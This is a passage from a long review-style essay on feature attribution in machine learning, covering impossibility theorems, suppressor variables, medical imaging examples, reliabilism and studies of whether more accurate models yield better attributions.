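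Some of these failures follow from the mathematics. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that attribution methods that are complete and linear can do no better than random guessing at inferring a model's behaviour if the class of possible models is moderately rich, as it easily is for neural networks. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the change in output from a baseline, and linear if its attributions for a sum of two models are the sums of their separate attributions. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

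Completeness causes trouble even in models with one input. Suppose three models all output 0 at $x = 0$ and 1 at $x = 2$. At $x = 2$, the first is rising, the second is flat and the third is falling after an earlier peak. With a baseline of 0, any complete method must give $x$ an attribution of 1 in all three models, so a user who wants to know what a slightly higher $x$ would do learns nothing from the attribution. The user could find out by running the model again with a slightly higher $x$, and Bilodeau and colleagues recommend such repeated runs once the user has defined the question.

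Cai and colleagues explain the failure of Integrated Gradients on SwinT with a similar example, the function $(x_1 - x_2)^2$ with an input of (1, 1) and a baseline of (0, 0). Changing either feature alone would change the output, but Integrated Gradients gives both an attribution of zero. Cai and colleagues suggest averaging over several paths from baseline to input. The smoothed version's results indicate that this may help in practice, but it cannot help here if the method treats the two features alike and stays complete, meaning that the attributions add up to the difference in output between input and baseline. That difference is zero, so both attributions must be zero.

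The theorems show that complete and linear methods can fail, but not that they fail on every trained network. They also do not cover gradient saliency or Grad-CAM, which are not complete. SHAP and Integrated Gradients still work for a user who only wants to divide up the difference between an output and a baseline.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof of a different result, that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. If one model follows the shadow and an equally good model follows the marker, a faithful ranking must put a different cue first for each. A ranking that stays the same for both models must be wrong about one of them, unless it is incomplete and leaves the two cues unranked. The theorem still allows a faithful attribution for one particular model, which is what the second premise requires.

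### The case for imperfect attributions

Defenders of attributions can fairly say that critics set the standard too high. Jacovi and Goldberg, who themselves criticize how researchers test explanations, argue that any explanation simpler than the model must lose information, so someone will always find a case where it is wrong. They would rather measure how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input, and decide whether that is faithful enough for the purpose.

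The evidence supports this approach. Smoothed Integrated Gradients worked on two very different networks, RISE found pixels that all four wafer classifiers depended on, and LIME passed on the colour counter once the image was divided sensibly. But RISE did badly on the product photographs, and plain Integrated Gradients did badly on SwinT, so a good result on one model does not necessarily carry over to another. A hospital would need to test the method on its own classifier, at least against a random ranking and with more than one way of removing pixels. People can also alter a model to change its attributions without changing its labels, which matters if the seller supplies the heatmaps.

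Attributions are easier to justify as a source of suspicions that someone then tests in another way. To find out whether a network relies on a hospital tag, a developer can paste the tag into other images and count how many labels change. Adebayo and colleagues used this test to classify their networks. It doesn't require a heatmap, but the developer has to think of the tag first. Lapuschkin and colleagues used heatmaps of horse photographs to identify copyright tags as a possible cue, then confirmed the suspicion by editing the pictures.

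## Accurate models whose reasons look wrong to an expert

The argument's third premise is that experts can recognise the right features. If they can, an attribution that a radiologist rates poorly is a sign that the model's classification rests on a bad reason. But a model can be right for a good reason and still have a faithful attribution that looks wrong. This happens when the model uses one feature to remove noise from another, or when it uses evidence that experts don't know about or can't see.

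### Suppressor variables

Suppose a model classifies patients as ill ($y = +1$) or healthy ($y = -1$) from two measurements. The first is $x_1 = y + n$, where $n$ is noise unrelated to the illness. The second is $x_2 = n$, from an instrument that picks up only the noise. Since $x_1 - x_2 = y$, a model that uses this difference is always right, even though $x_2$ is unrelated to $y$. Statisticians call a feature like $x_2$ a suppressor variable because a model uses it to cancel noise in another feature.

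If half the patients are ill and the noise has a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3, the best possible accuracies are:

| Measurements available | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| $x_2$ only | 50% |
| $x_1$ only | 63% |
| Both | 100% |

For an ill patient with $n = 3$, $x_1 = 4$ and $x_2 = 3$. The gradient of the model's output is 1 for $x_1$ and −1 for $x_2$, so Integrated Gradients from a zero baseline gives attributions of 4 and −3. They add up to the model's output, 1, as they should. For a healthy patient with the same noise, the attributions are 2 and −3, so the one larger in magnitude goes to the measurement unrelated to the illness.

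An expert who knows that the second instrument measures only noise would probably rate these attributions poorly. But they are faithful, because the model depends on $x_2$. Setting $x_2$ to zero for every patient would reduce accuracy from 100% to 63%.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived how many methods behave in a more general version of the example, where the two measurements share only part of their noise. Gradient saliency, LIME, Integrated Gradients and the usual forms of SHAP all assign importance to the suppressor. Removing the suppressor also lowers performance, so tests that remove a feature and measure the loss would not show that these attributions are mistaken. Ranking the features doesn't help either, because the suppressor can have the largest weight. If the second instrument recorded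 $n/2$ instead of $n$, the perfect rule would be $x_1 - 2x_2$, and gradient saliency would rate the suppressor twice as important as the informative measurement.

Suppressors also occur in ordinary medical data. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure depends on age, a model may need a patient's age to determine whether a reading is high. Similarly, a hiring model may put weight on a protected attribute such as sex to remove its influence from another feature.

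Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, describe a blood test for diabetes taken by patients who ignored the instruction to skip breakfast. In their simplified model, a patient's blood glucose is

$$G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + U$$

where $C$ is the carbohydrate eaten at breakfast in grams, $Y$ is 1 for patients with diabetes and 0 for others, and $U$ is noise with a standard deviation of 10. Diabetes affects 15% of the patients, and breakfast size is unrelated to it. Now take two patients who both have a reading of 145. One ate 20 grams, so the expected reading is 93 without diabetes and 133 with it, and diabetes is almost certain. The other ate 100 grams, so the expected readings are 125 and 165. The actual reading is exactly halfway between them, and the probability of diabetes stays at 15%.

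A good model will therefore lower its estimate for patients who ate more, and SHAP values can show a large breakfast as evidence against diabetes. A doctor could easily misread this as a claim that large breakfasts protect against diabetes, and reject the model. Martin and Haufe's alternative assigns breakfast no importance. It calculates what each feature would indicate if someone had set the other features by intervention instead of observing them, which requires knowing what causes what. But a doctor who wants to know why the second patient's estimate is only 15% needs to know that breakfast affected it.

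Relying on a suppressor can be a sound reason if one considers the features together. In the first example, $x_2$ by itself is unrelated to the illness, but the difference between $x_1$ and $x_2$ is related to it. The reason stays sound as long as both instruments pick up the same noise. At a hospital where the second instrument picked up unrelated noise of the same size, the rule's accuracy would fall to 59%, below the 63% achievable with $x_1$ alone.

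### What counts as a correct explanation

Haufe and colleagues conclude that an explanation can be correct in several senses, depending on what the user needs to know. Researchers should therefore define the question before designing a method to answer it. A developer removing unused inputs needs to know that the model depends on $x_2$, while a scientist looking for signs of the illness needs to know that $x_2$ isn't one. A single list of attributions can serve both only if it also states each feature's role.

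Haufe and colleagues propose that, for purposes such as checking a model against expert knowledge or discovering new signs of a disease, a method may call a feature important only if the feature is statistically associated with the label. Integrated Gradients fails this condition in the example. The Pattern method satisfies it by using the covariance between each feature and the model's output, which is 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. An expert would probably prefer those numbers, but a hospital could not tell from them that the model depends on the second instrument.

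The condition is also too strict for features that matter only in combination. Suppose two people each toss a coin, and the label is +1 if the coins match and −1 if they don't. Neither coin alone is associated with the label, but together they determine it. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, use an equivalent example to show that a feature can be irrelevant alone but relevant given the others. They compare several definitions of irrelevance, including statistical and causal ones, and like Haufe and colleagues, don't try to pick one that is correct for every purpose. Martin and Haufe also accept that examining features one at a time is not enough.

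Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, try to handle combinations and suppressors at once. Their method, PatternLocal, fits a simple linear model around one case, as LIME does, then uses similar training cases to convert the model's weights into covariances. In a small example where the label depended on the product of two hidden signals, PatternLocal attributed almost no importance to the suppressor, while LIME and SHAP attributed a lot. It also did better than other attribution methods on most of the synthetic images they tried, with classifiers that were more than 90% accurate. But simple edge detectors did as well or better on one set of images with shifted and rotated shapes. The method also needs training data similar to the case being explained.

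The survey *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) notes that an odd-looking attribution can also result from a flaw in the attribution method. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested this with photographs of cats and dogs. They put a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in one training set, on half of each in another, and on none in a third. Networks trained on the first set learned to use the watermark. Their AUC fell from 0.92 on similar test images to 0.79 on images where the watermark was no longer associated with either animal.

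Yet the heatmaps highlighted the watermark whether or not the network had learned to use it, even when no training image contained one. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained more than 45% of the variation in how much attribution fell on that area, while the training set explained at most 3%. Clark and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps mostly follow whatever stands out in the picture. Their study covers five methods, including Integrated Gradients but not Grad-CAM or LIME. It weakens the evidence for a shortcut from heatmaps that highlight copyright tags on horse pictures, although Lapuschkin and colleagues also had more direct evidence from editing the pictures.

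### Signals that experts did not know

Ophthalmologists cannot normally tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina. In *Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs via Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2018) reported a network that could, with an AUC of 0.97. An expert would have had no standard for judging its heatmaps. Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) noted in a letter, *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, that nobody had yet replicated the result.

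Later studies also found the signal, though with lower scores. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUC of 0.93. Accuracy was 86.5% on photographs from the same source as the training data and 78.6% on photographs from an eye hospital. *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography* (Munk, Kurmann and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUC of 0.80 on a mixed group of patients. Because the signal was found at several clinics, it is unlikely to come entirely from one clinic's practices, but these results don't show what it is.

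In *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery* (2023), Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues trained a network on retinal photographs and used its heatmaps and similar tools to list possible differences between men and women. They then measured those features without the network. Testing many features at once produces false positives, so they used 100 new photographs to shorten the list and another 400 to test the remaining features. In men, the area around the optic disc was darker and the blood vessels had more branches.

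These differences are small. The largest was 0.30 standard deviations, and the p-values of the five reported differences ranged from 0.014 to 0.048. If the feature with the largest difference is normally distributed in each sex, the best cut-off would classify only about 56% of people correctly. All five features together would reach about 61% if they were independent, far below the networks' accuracy. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* reports that a larger set of measured features, including the shape of the optic disc and the paths of the vessels, had an AUC of 0.78 in young adults. Researchers can therefore identify part of the signal, but probably not all of it.

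People can learn to see some of the new features. In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues trained 26 ophthalmologists to look for them. Before training, the ophthalmologists did no better than chance or than people with no expertise, and afterwards they did much better. Training can therefore change an expert's judgment of a heatmap even if the model stays the same.

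Pathologists usually grade a breast tumour by its cancer cells, for instance by the shape of their nuclei and how often they divide. In *Systematic Analysis of Breast Cancer Morphology Uncovers Stromal Features Associated with Survival*, Beck, Sangoi and colleagues (2011) used a program to measure 6,642 features of both the cancer cells and the stroma, the supporting tissue around them. The program's score was associated with survival among 248 patients in the Netherlands and 328 in Vancouver, and known clinical and molecular factors did not explain the link. Three features of the stroma were more strongly associated with survival than the features of the cancer cells in the model. A pathologist who expected the evidence to be in the cancer cells could have rated a heatmap poorly for highlighting the stroma.

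Later work supports the finding. *A Population-Level Digital Histologic Biomarker for Enhanced Prognosis of Invasive Breast Cancer* (Amgad, Hodge and colleagues, 2024) introduced a new score and tested it on three independent groups of patients. The score predicted survival better than pathologists' grades, largely because of features of the stroma and immune cells. This is strong evidence that the signal is real, because the features have names, anyone can measure them on new slides, and survival does not depend on a pathologist's opinion.

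An expert panel can help distinguish such signals from shortcuts. In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023) trained an image generator to change one visual attribute at a time, so that a panel of clinicians, engineers and social scientists could see which changes affected a classifier's output. Some were familiar, such as narrower retinal arteries for high blood pressure, but others were suspicious. For example, thicker eyeliner raised the predicted probability of low haemoglobin. The panel suspected that the classifier had picked up the patient's sex and age, since low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age.

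More visible vessels in the choroid, the layer behind the retina, raised the predicted probability that a patient was male, whereas earlier research suggested the opposite. The panel thought that differences in short-sightedness or pigmentation between the men and women in this dataset might explain this. Pale eyelid margins, which could be a sign of a gland disease that is more common in people with diabetes, raised the predicted probability of high blood sugar. Lang and colleagues treat these interpretations as hypotheses. Researchers could test the eyelid hypothesis by measuring paleness directly in new patients and checking whether it is still associated with blood sugar among people of the same age and sex.

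Some signals may be beyond what an expert can learn to see. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) studied what they call non-robust features, which are patterns that help predict a label but that an adversary can reverse by changing the pixels very slightly. They altered small photographs from ten classes, almost invisibly, until a network assigned each one to a different class. They then labeled each photograph with that class, so nearly all the labels looked wrong to a person, and trained a new network on these pictures alone.

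On ordinary test photographs with the correct labels, the new network was 63.3% accurate, where guessing would give 10%. In a stricter version, every class took the label of the next class in the list, so a network that relied on the visible object would answer wrongly on the test. Accuracy was still 43.7%, so the network must have learned something useful from changes that people could barely see.

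It isn't clear how sound these features are as reasons. *Adversarial Examples Are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) describes invisible changes that fooled one network but taught a new one nothing useful, so not all such changes contain real features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that non-robust features were much less useful to models trained by other methods, such as filling in hidden parts of pictures, and compares these features to shortcuts. Researchers could settle the question for a particular use by testing whether the features still predict the label with other cameras and image formats. Even if they do, a classifier that depends on them is a poor choice wherever someone has a motive to tamper with the input.

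### Whether reliability is enough

If experts can be wrong about reasons, a hospital might do better to judge a model only by how often it is right. Bertrand Russell's example of a stopped clock, from *Human Knowledge* (1948), helps to show what this would involve. A person who thinks a stopped clock is working happens to look at it when it shows the right time. The person's belief about the time is true, but it is not knowledge, because it is true by luck.

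A high held-out score rules out a lucky guess, but it doesn't show that the classifier works in conditions that the test left out. A stopped clock can pass a limited test in the same way. A stopped twelve-hour clock is right for only two of the 1,440 minutes in a day, while a working clock is right at other times too, so anyone who checked the stopped clock at random times would soon find the fault. But if it had stopped at twelve, a person who checked it only at noon would find it right every day.

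The case for relying on tested performance has two premises:

1. A user is justified in accepting an output if a reliable process produced it, meaning one that is right often enough.
2. Tests can show that a classifier is reliable without showing how it works.

So a user can be justified in accepting a classifier's output without knowing its reasons.

The first premise comes from computational reliabilism. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, contrasts this position with the view that justification requires showing how an algorithm's inner workings produce its output. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) describes computational reliabilism as a frequentist approach because it bases justification on how often a method is right. In *Grounds for trust* (2019), Durán and Formanek argue that evidence of reliability can include more than a single test score, such as checks that the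 program does what its designers intended, its robustness to changes, its record of past successes and failures, and expert knowledge.

*Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (London, 2019) supports the second premise with examples from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still don't fully know why lithium stabilises mood. Theories of how diseases work are often incomplete or wrong, so London argues that careful testing can matter more than an explanation. London would still limit classifiers to the specific tasks they have been tested on.

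Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, reach a similar conclusion by examining the weaknesses of explanations. A heatmap can show which part of an image a model used but not what it detected there, so people assume it detected what they would have seen. Current explanation methods therefore cannot justify trust in a decision about an individual patient. Ghassemi and colleagues recommend thorough testing, including at other hospitals, as a more direct way to protect patients.

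These arguments refute the claim that nobody may use a model without understanding it. If a classifier has worked well on a hospital's own patients, the hospital has a reason to trust it that no heatmap could replace. But the first premise doesn't specify which process has to be reliable, which philosophers call the generality problem. The classifier that followed the hospital marker was right in 95% of cases at one hospital and 50% at another. Whether it counts as reliable depends on whether it is judged at the first hospital or in general.

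The drug analogy is also weaker than it looks. Patients differ, but aspirin contains the same molecule in every hospital, whereas the images a classifier receives can change whenever a hospital buys a new scanner or updates its software. A test may also include too few patients from the relevant group for errors among them to change the score much.

Rudin (2019) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that people should use models they can inspect directly when the stakes are high. One reason is that users often have information that the model lacks. A doctor who knows that a patient ate breakfast needs to know whether the model already accounts for it. The doctor cannot tell this from a black box, even one that did well in every test.

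Inspection also has limits, even for very simple models. Haufe and colleagues point out that the perfect rule in the suppressor example is a linear model with only two weights, and that people still misread the weight on $x_2$. To interpret that weight, they also need to know how the two measurements relate to each other and to the illness.

Still, knowing a classifier's reasons can reveal problems that tests miss. Someone who knows that a classifier relies on a hospital's marker can predict, before any patient is harmed, that it will fail where staff use no marker. DeGrave and colleagues warned that further tests might not reveal the shortcut if it also worked at the hospitals that ran them. Knowing the reasons matters more when conditions may change or when errors take a long time to discover, and least when a model is used under the conditions of the test and people keep checking its results.

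### Whether explanations should be plausible

Many studies judge attributions by their agreement with experts. Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023) argue in *Rethinking AI Explainability and Plausibility* that plausibility should not be a goal of evaluation. People often explain a decision to share reasoning that the listener would not have thought of, and scoring an explanation by its agreement with the listener's own penalises such reasoning. A heatmap that highlighted the stroma before pathologists considered it important would have scored badly.

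Their other main point is that tuning explanations to be plausible may lead users to trust wrong answers. People usually take a plausible explanation from another person as a sign that the decision is right. That sign becomes useless if developers tune a method to produce plausible explanations whether or not the model is right. Jin and colleagues would allow plausibility only as a stand-in for how people will interpret an explanation. For example, a developer could use it to check that explanations look worse when the model is wrong.

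*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) calls it dangerous to judge explanations by what people already know. The review *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) reports that some researchers think checking whether an explanation looks reasonable tests the model's accuracy, not the explanation's faithfulness. That claim is too strong, because an accurate model can have an explanation that looks unreasonable, as the suppressor example shows.

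Several papers support keeping plausibility as a criterion. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) argues that people cannot make sense of an explanation without it, and *Unifying VXAI* (2025) includes it because it helps people accept and interpret explanations. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) calls for explanations that are both plausible and faithful. *Rubrik's Cube* (2025) acknowledges that rewarding plausibility might encourage deception but still lets raters mark down evidence they find implausible.

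The first of these objections rests on a confusion between understandable explanations and expected ones. A doctor can easily understand the explanation "The model lowered its estimate because the patient had eaten a large breakfast", and can accept it after hearing why breakfast matters. That explanation would still score badly against a list of known signs of diabetes. Acceptance is also a doubtful goal, because users should not accept an explanation of a model that relies on a hospital marker.

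A better objection is that experts sometimes know nearly all the relevant evidence. If a classifier is supposed to find broken bones in X-rays, and tests have shown that its heatmaps are faithful, a heatmap that covers the corner of the film is good evidence of a problem with the classifier. Here the expert is judging the model, not the attribution method, and Jin and colleagues' argument has much less force. But a low rating would not identify the problem, and a developer would need further checks to tell the possible causes apart:

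| Possible cause | What the developer would find |
|---|---|
| Shortcut | Changing the feature changes the output, but the feature does not go with the true label at other hospitals |
| Suppressor | The feature does not predict the label alone, but improves predictions when combined with another feature |
| Unfamiliar signal | The feature, measured without the model, predicts the label at other hospitals and after allowing for known causes |
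| Faulty attribution | Changing the feature hardly affects the output |

The checks can mislead. A feature that matters only in combination, like either coin in the matching example, would look like a suppressor. A redundant feature would look like a faulty attribution if the developer changed it alone, because the model could still use the feature that duplicates it. An expert can help with both problems by suggesting which features belong together, which is often a better use of the expert's time than rating how sensible the heatmap looks.

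## Whether more accurate models have better attributions

Even if shortcuts, unfaithful maps and mistaken experts are common, more accurate models might have better attributions on average. The argument could then still be a useful rule of thumb if it fails as a proof. Researchers can check this by scoring a set of models on both accuracy and attribution quality and comparing the scores. The results depend heavily on which models they compare and how they measure attribution quality.

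### Birds and kahikatea trees

The most direct test is *Studying and Exploiting the Relationship Between Model Accuracy and Explanation Quality*, by Jia, Frank and colleagues (2021), a different group from the one that audited the wafer classifiers. They trained seven image networks, with designs dating from 2012 to 2017, on two tasks. One was to recognise 200 kinds of birds in 11,788 photographs. The other was to tell whether a photograph contains a kahikatea, a conifer native to New Zealand, and had only 534 photographs. Experts marked the pixels showing kahikatea. For the birds, the researchers used existing boxes around each bird, which also contain some background.

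They measured the quality of an attribution map by the area under the ROC curve (AUC) between the map and the mask. This is the chance that a random pixel inside the mask has a higher attribution than a random pixel outside it. Suppose an image has six pixels and the expert marked the first two:

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert mask | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
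| Attribution | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |

There are eight pairs of a marked and an unmarked pixel. Pixel 1 has a higher attribution than all four unmarked pixels, and pixel 2 has a higher attribution than three of them, so the AUC is 7/8 = 0.875. A random map has an average AUC of 0.5. The AUC doesn't depend on a cut-off between highlighted and unhighlighted pixels, whereas precision and recall can change a lot with the cut-off. In one of the researchers' examples, raising the cut-off from 0 to 0.1 increased precision from 0.29 to 0.66 and reduced recall from 0.48 to 0.11.

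Jia and colleagues averaged this score over the test images for each network and each of four attribution methods, then calculated its correlation with accuracy across the seven networks. The table shows their results, along with what the correlations become if one recalculates them without a single influential network:

| Method | Birds | Birds without AlexNet | Trees | Trees without DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
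| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.563 | −0.03 | 0.738 | 0.53 |
| Gradient saliency | 0.620 | 0.13 | 0.698 | 0.54 |
| GradientShap | 0.516 | −0.52 | 0.669 | 0.42 |
| Backpropagation | 0.747 | 0.15 | 0.787 | 0.76 |

All eight of the original correlations are positive, and Jia and colleagues describe them as strong empirical support for the claim that more accurate models have better explanations. But with only seven networks, a correlation has to exceed about 0.754 to be significant at the 5% level, and only one of the eight does. The eight results are also not independent, because they all use the same networks.

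The bird results depend almost entirely on AlexNet, the oldest network. Its maps were among the worst, and its accuracy was 49.5%, compared with 61.4% to 76.5% for the other six networks. Among those six, accuracy was only weakly related to map quality for three of the methods and negatively related for GradientShap. Inception-V3, the most accurate network on the birds, had worse maps than ResNet-50 with every method.

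The tree results hold up better when one network is left out, but they depend on very small differences in accuracy. Accuracies ranged from 0.926 to 0.981 on a test set of 108 photographs, so the worst network labelled 100 correctly and the best 106. Map quality ranged from 0.470 to 0.631, so some networks with accuracies above 90% had maps no better than random ones, and an expert would probably not have called any of the maps good.

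Two features of the method could also produce a correlation unrelated to what the networks learned. First, each map explains the label the network predicted, right or wrong, and the averages include both. If maps for wrong labels fit the bird less well, a less accurate network will get a lower average even if its maps for right labels are just as good. This could matter for the birds, where the networks made many errors. The second feature is the use of Guided Backprop, whose maps hardly changed when other researchers randomised a network's weights. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backprop map, and Jia and colleagues cite the paper that introduced Guided Backprop for their backpropagation method. With these methods, some of the differences in map quality may come from the networks' designs.

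### Accuracy and map quality during training

Jia and colleagues also tracked each network over 50 epochs (passes through the training data). Map quality correlated positively with accuracy across the epochs for every network and method, with correlations from 0.211 to 0.974 for the birds and from 0.358 to 0.801 for the trees.

These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because any two quantities that rise during training will be correlated over the epochs. If both rise for the first ten epochs and then level off, the correlation will be close to 1 even if neither affects the other. A better test would be whether map quality improves in the same epochs as accuracy. Still, the result is some evidence that the networks did not improve mainly by learning to use the background. If they had, their maps should have moved away from the birds and trees, but they moved towards them.

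### Choosing a model by its maps

If good attribution maps are a sign of a good model, they should help a developer choose between models. Jia and colleagues illustrate this with two decision trees that are equally accurate on the small validation set used to choose between them. Only one tree uses both features that cause the label, so an expert who knows those features has a reason to prefer it.

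To test the idea on networks, the researchers divided the kahikatea photographs into 20% for training, 10% for validation and 70% for testing. They saved each network after every epoch, which gave 50 candidates, and chose the one with the highest value of

$$\text{score}(f) = \alpha \cdot \text{accuracy}(f) + (1-\alpha)\cdot \text{map quality}(f)$$

on the validation photographs. With $\alpha = 1$, this is the usual choice by accuracy alone. They repeated the experiment ten times for each of several values of $\alpha$. Average accuracy on the test photographs was as follows:

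| Network | Accuracy alone (α = 1) | Equal weights (α = 0.5) | Map quality alone (α = 0) | Best value of α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 81.18% | 82.06% | 79.95% | 82.06% |
| DenseNet | 82.42% | 82.09% | 81.37% | 83.24% |
| Inception-V3 | 82.20% | 82.23% | 76.87% | 82.50% |
| ResNet-18 | 82.72% | 82.99% | 83.08% | 83.08% |
| ResNet-50 | 83.43% | 83.68% | 82.64% | 83.68% |
| SqueezeNet | 82.01% | 81.92% | 77.28% | 82.01% |
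| VGG-11 | 84.42% | 84.64% | 83.71% | 84.78% |

Even with the best value of $\alpha$, every network gained less than one percentage point of accuracy, and SqueezeNet gained nothing. These gains overstate what a developer would get, because a developer would have to fix $\alpha$ before seeing the test results. With equal weights, the average gain over the seven networks is about 0.2 points, or less than one photograph in a test set of about 374. Choosing by map quality alone lowered accuracy for six of the seven, by more than 5 points for Inception-V3.

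In a further test on AlexNet, the researchers used expert masks for only some of the validation photographs. The largest gain, 1.4 points, came with masks for 30%, 60% or 90% of the photographs, while masks for all of them gave a gain of at most 0.9 points. More expert information should not make the choice worse, so much of this variation is probably noise.

The experiment could also have missed the main benefit of sound reasons, because the test photographs came from the same collection as the validation photographs. Maps would be more useful for choosing a model that has to work on photographs from another region, which the experiment did not test.

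Explanations can also help a developer find a fault in the data. *Leveraging Explainable AI Methods Towards Identifying Classification Issues on IDS Datasets* (2023) describes a program that classified attacks on computer networks. Its SHAP values differed substantially from what security experts would expect. The researchers then noticed that each broad class of attack in the dataset combined several types, some with far more records than others. When they trained a new model to recognise the individual types, classification improved considerably and the SHAP values came closer to expert knowledge. Accuracy and attributions improved together, but probably because the same badly defined labels had harmed both. This is also a single case, and the researchers changed the task along with the model.

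### Stable attributions

Liu and Udell (2020), in *Impact of Accuracy on Model Interpretations*, compared models on 25 tabular datasets and found that interpretation quality rose with accuracy. They lowered accuracy by training on smaller and smaller parts of the data. At each size, they drew 200 random samples, fitted a model to each, and ranked the model's features by importance. They had no expert judgments, so they measured quality by whether a method ranked the features in the same order each time.

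One of Liu and Udell's measures counts the swaps of neighbouring features needed to turn one ranking into another. The rankings A, B, C and B, A, C differ by one swap out of three possible pairs, a distance of 1/3. Liu and Udell gave more weight to swaps near the top, looked only at the first ten features, and reversed the scale so that 1 means identical rankings. Their other measure is the share of samples that gave the most common top three. They call this a bound on how often the method finds the true top three, because no top three can occur more often than the most common one.

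Both measures increased as the F1 score went from low (0.5 to 0.65) to high (above 0.8). SHAP with XGBoost, a model built from many decision trees, was the most stable method at low scores, while the plain weights of a logistic regression gave the most stable overall rankings at high scores. Liu and Udell conclude that if several kinds of model are accurate, the simpler ones may be easier to interpret reliably.

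However, a ranking can be stable and still put a shortcut first every time. In the original hospital example, the shadow is right in 85% of cases and the marker in 95%. In a random sample of 20 patients, the shadow will be right more often than the marker about 8% of the time, but in a sample of 200 this will almost never happen. More data therefore makes the ranking more stable by reliably putting the marker first. The experiment has a related weakness. Small samples make both the model and its feature rankings vary more, so the two measures could rise with accuracy simply because both benefit from more data.

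### Ninety checkpoints

In *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability*, Göller, Amjad and colleagues (2026) varied accuracy over a much wider range. They used three convolutional networks. VGG16 has the simplest design, ResNet50 adds connections that skip layers, and ConvNeXt-Tiny borrows several ideas from transformers. They trained each network separately on three sets of 80 ImageNet classes and saved ten versions at different stages of each training run, which gave 90 versions with accuracies from about 10% to 80%.

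They applied Grad-CAM and CRAFT, a method that looks for recurring patterns in a network's internal activity and estimates how much each pattern contributes to the output. They did not compare the results with human masks. Instead, they measured faithfulness, dependence on the network's weights, stability when the image changes slightly, and simplicity, meaning how far the attribution concentrates on a few features. As accuracy rose, these changed as follows:

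| Property | Grad-CAM | CRAFT |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | No consistent trend | Better on two of three measures for ResNet50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny, no clear change for VGG16 |
| Dependence on weights | No trend, and the tests were unsuitable | Worse for ResNet50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny, no trend for VGG16 |
| Stability | Much worse for VGG16 and ResNet50, slightly worse for ConvNeXt-Tiny at the end | Worse for ConvNeXt-Tiny only |
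| Simplicity | Better for VGG16, somewhat better for ResNet50 | Almost no change |

The paper's introduction differs from its detailed results. It states that as training progresses, ResNet50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny improve in faithfulness, dependence on weights and stability, while their explanations become less simple. The detailed results support only the improvement in faithfulness, and only for CRAFT. The other properties either do not improve or change in the opposite direction, so the results section is the better guide.

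Whether accuracy appears to help in this study depends on what a developer needs. Higher accuracy went with more faithful CRAFT explanations on the two newer designs, but also with Grad-CAM maps that were less stable when the image changed slightly.

### Agreement with the parts people find important

The best-known evidence against the rule of thumb is *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022), which compared 84 networks with human importance maps for ImageNet photographs. Most of the maps came from ClickMe, an online game in which players mark the parts of a picture that matter for recognising the object, and a neural network tries to name the object from those parts. A pixel's importance is the probability that a player marked it. Players mostly chose parts of the object, such as an animal's face or the blade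 of a shovel.

For each network and picture, Fel and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between the network's gradient saliency map and the human map. Maps from two groups of players had an average correlation of 0.66 with each other, so they divided each network's result by 0.66. A score of 100% would mean that a network's maps match human maps as closely as the two groups' maps match each other.

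DenseNet121, a moderately accurate network, had the highest score for agreement with people, 38%, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.25. Among networks more accurate than DenseNet121, agreement fell as accuracy rose. The most accurate network, a version of ConvNeXt, was 85.8% accurate but scored 22%, the same as BagNet33, which was only 63% accurate. The researchers also scored the average of all the human maps, a single map that mostly highlights the centre of the picture. Only half of the 84 networks scored higher than this fixed map.

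The pattern appeared again with 200 maps from an earlier game in which both players were people. It also appeared in an experiment that did not rely on the networks' heatmaps, which is useful because gradient saliency maps are noisy and could be noisier for some designs than for others. The researchers showed 199 people only some of a picture's important pixels and gave them about half a second to say whether it showed an animal. The networks did the same task, and the researchers compared how quickly accuracy improved as more pixels were shown. BagNet33 was the most similar to people, while more accurate networks tended to be less similar.

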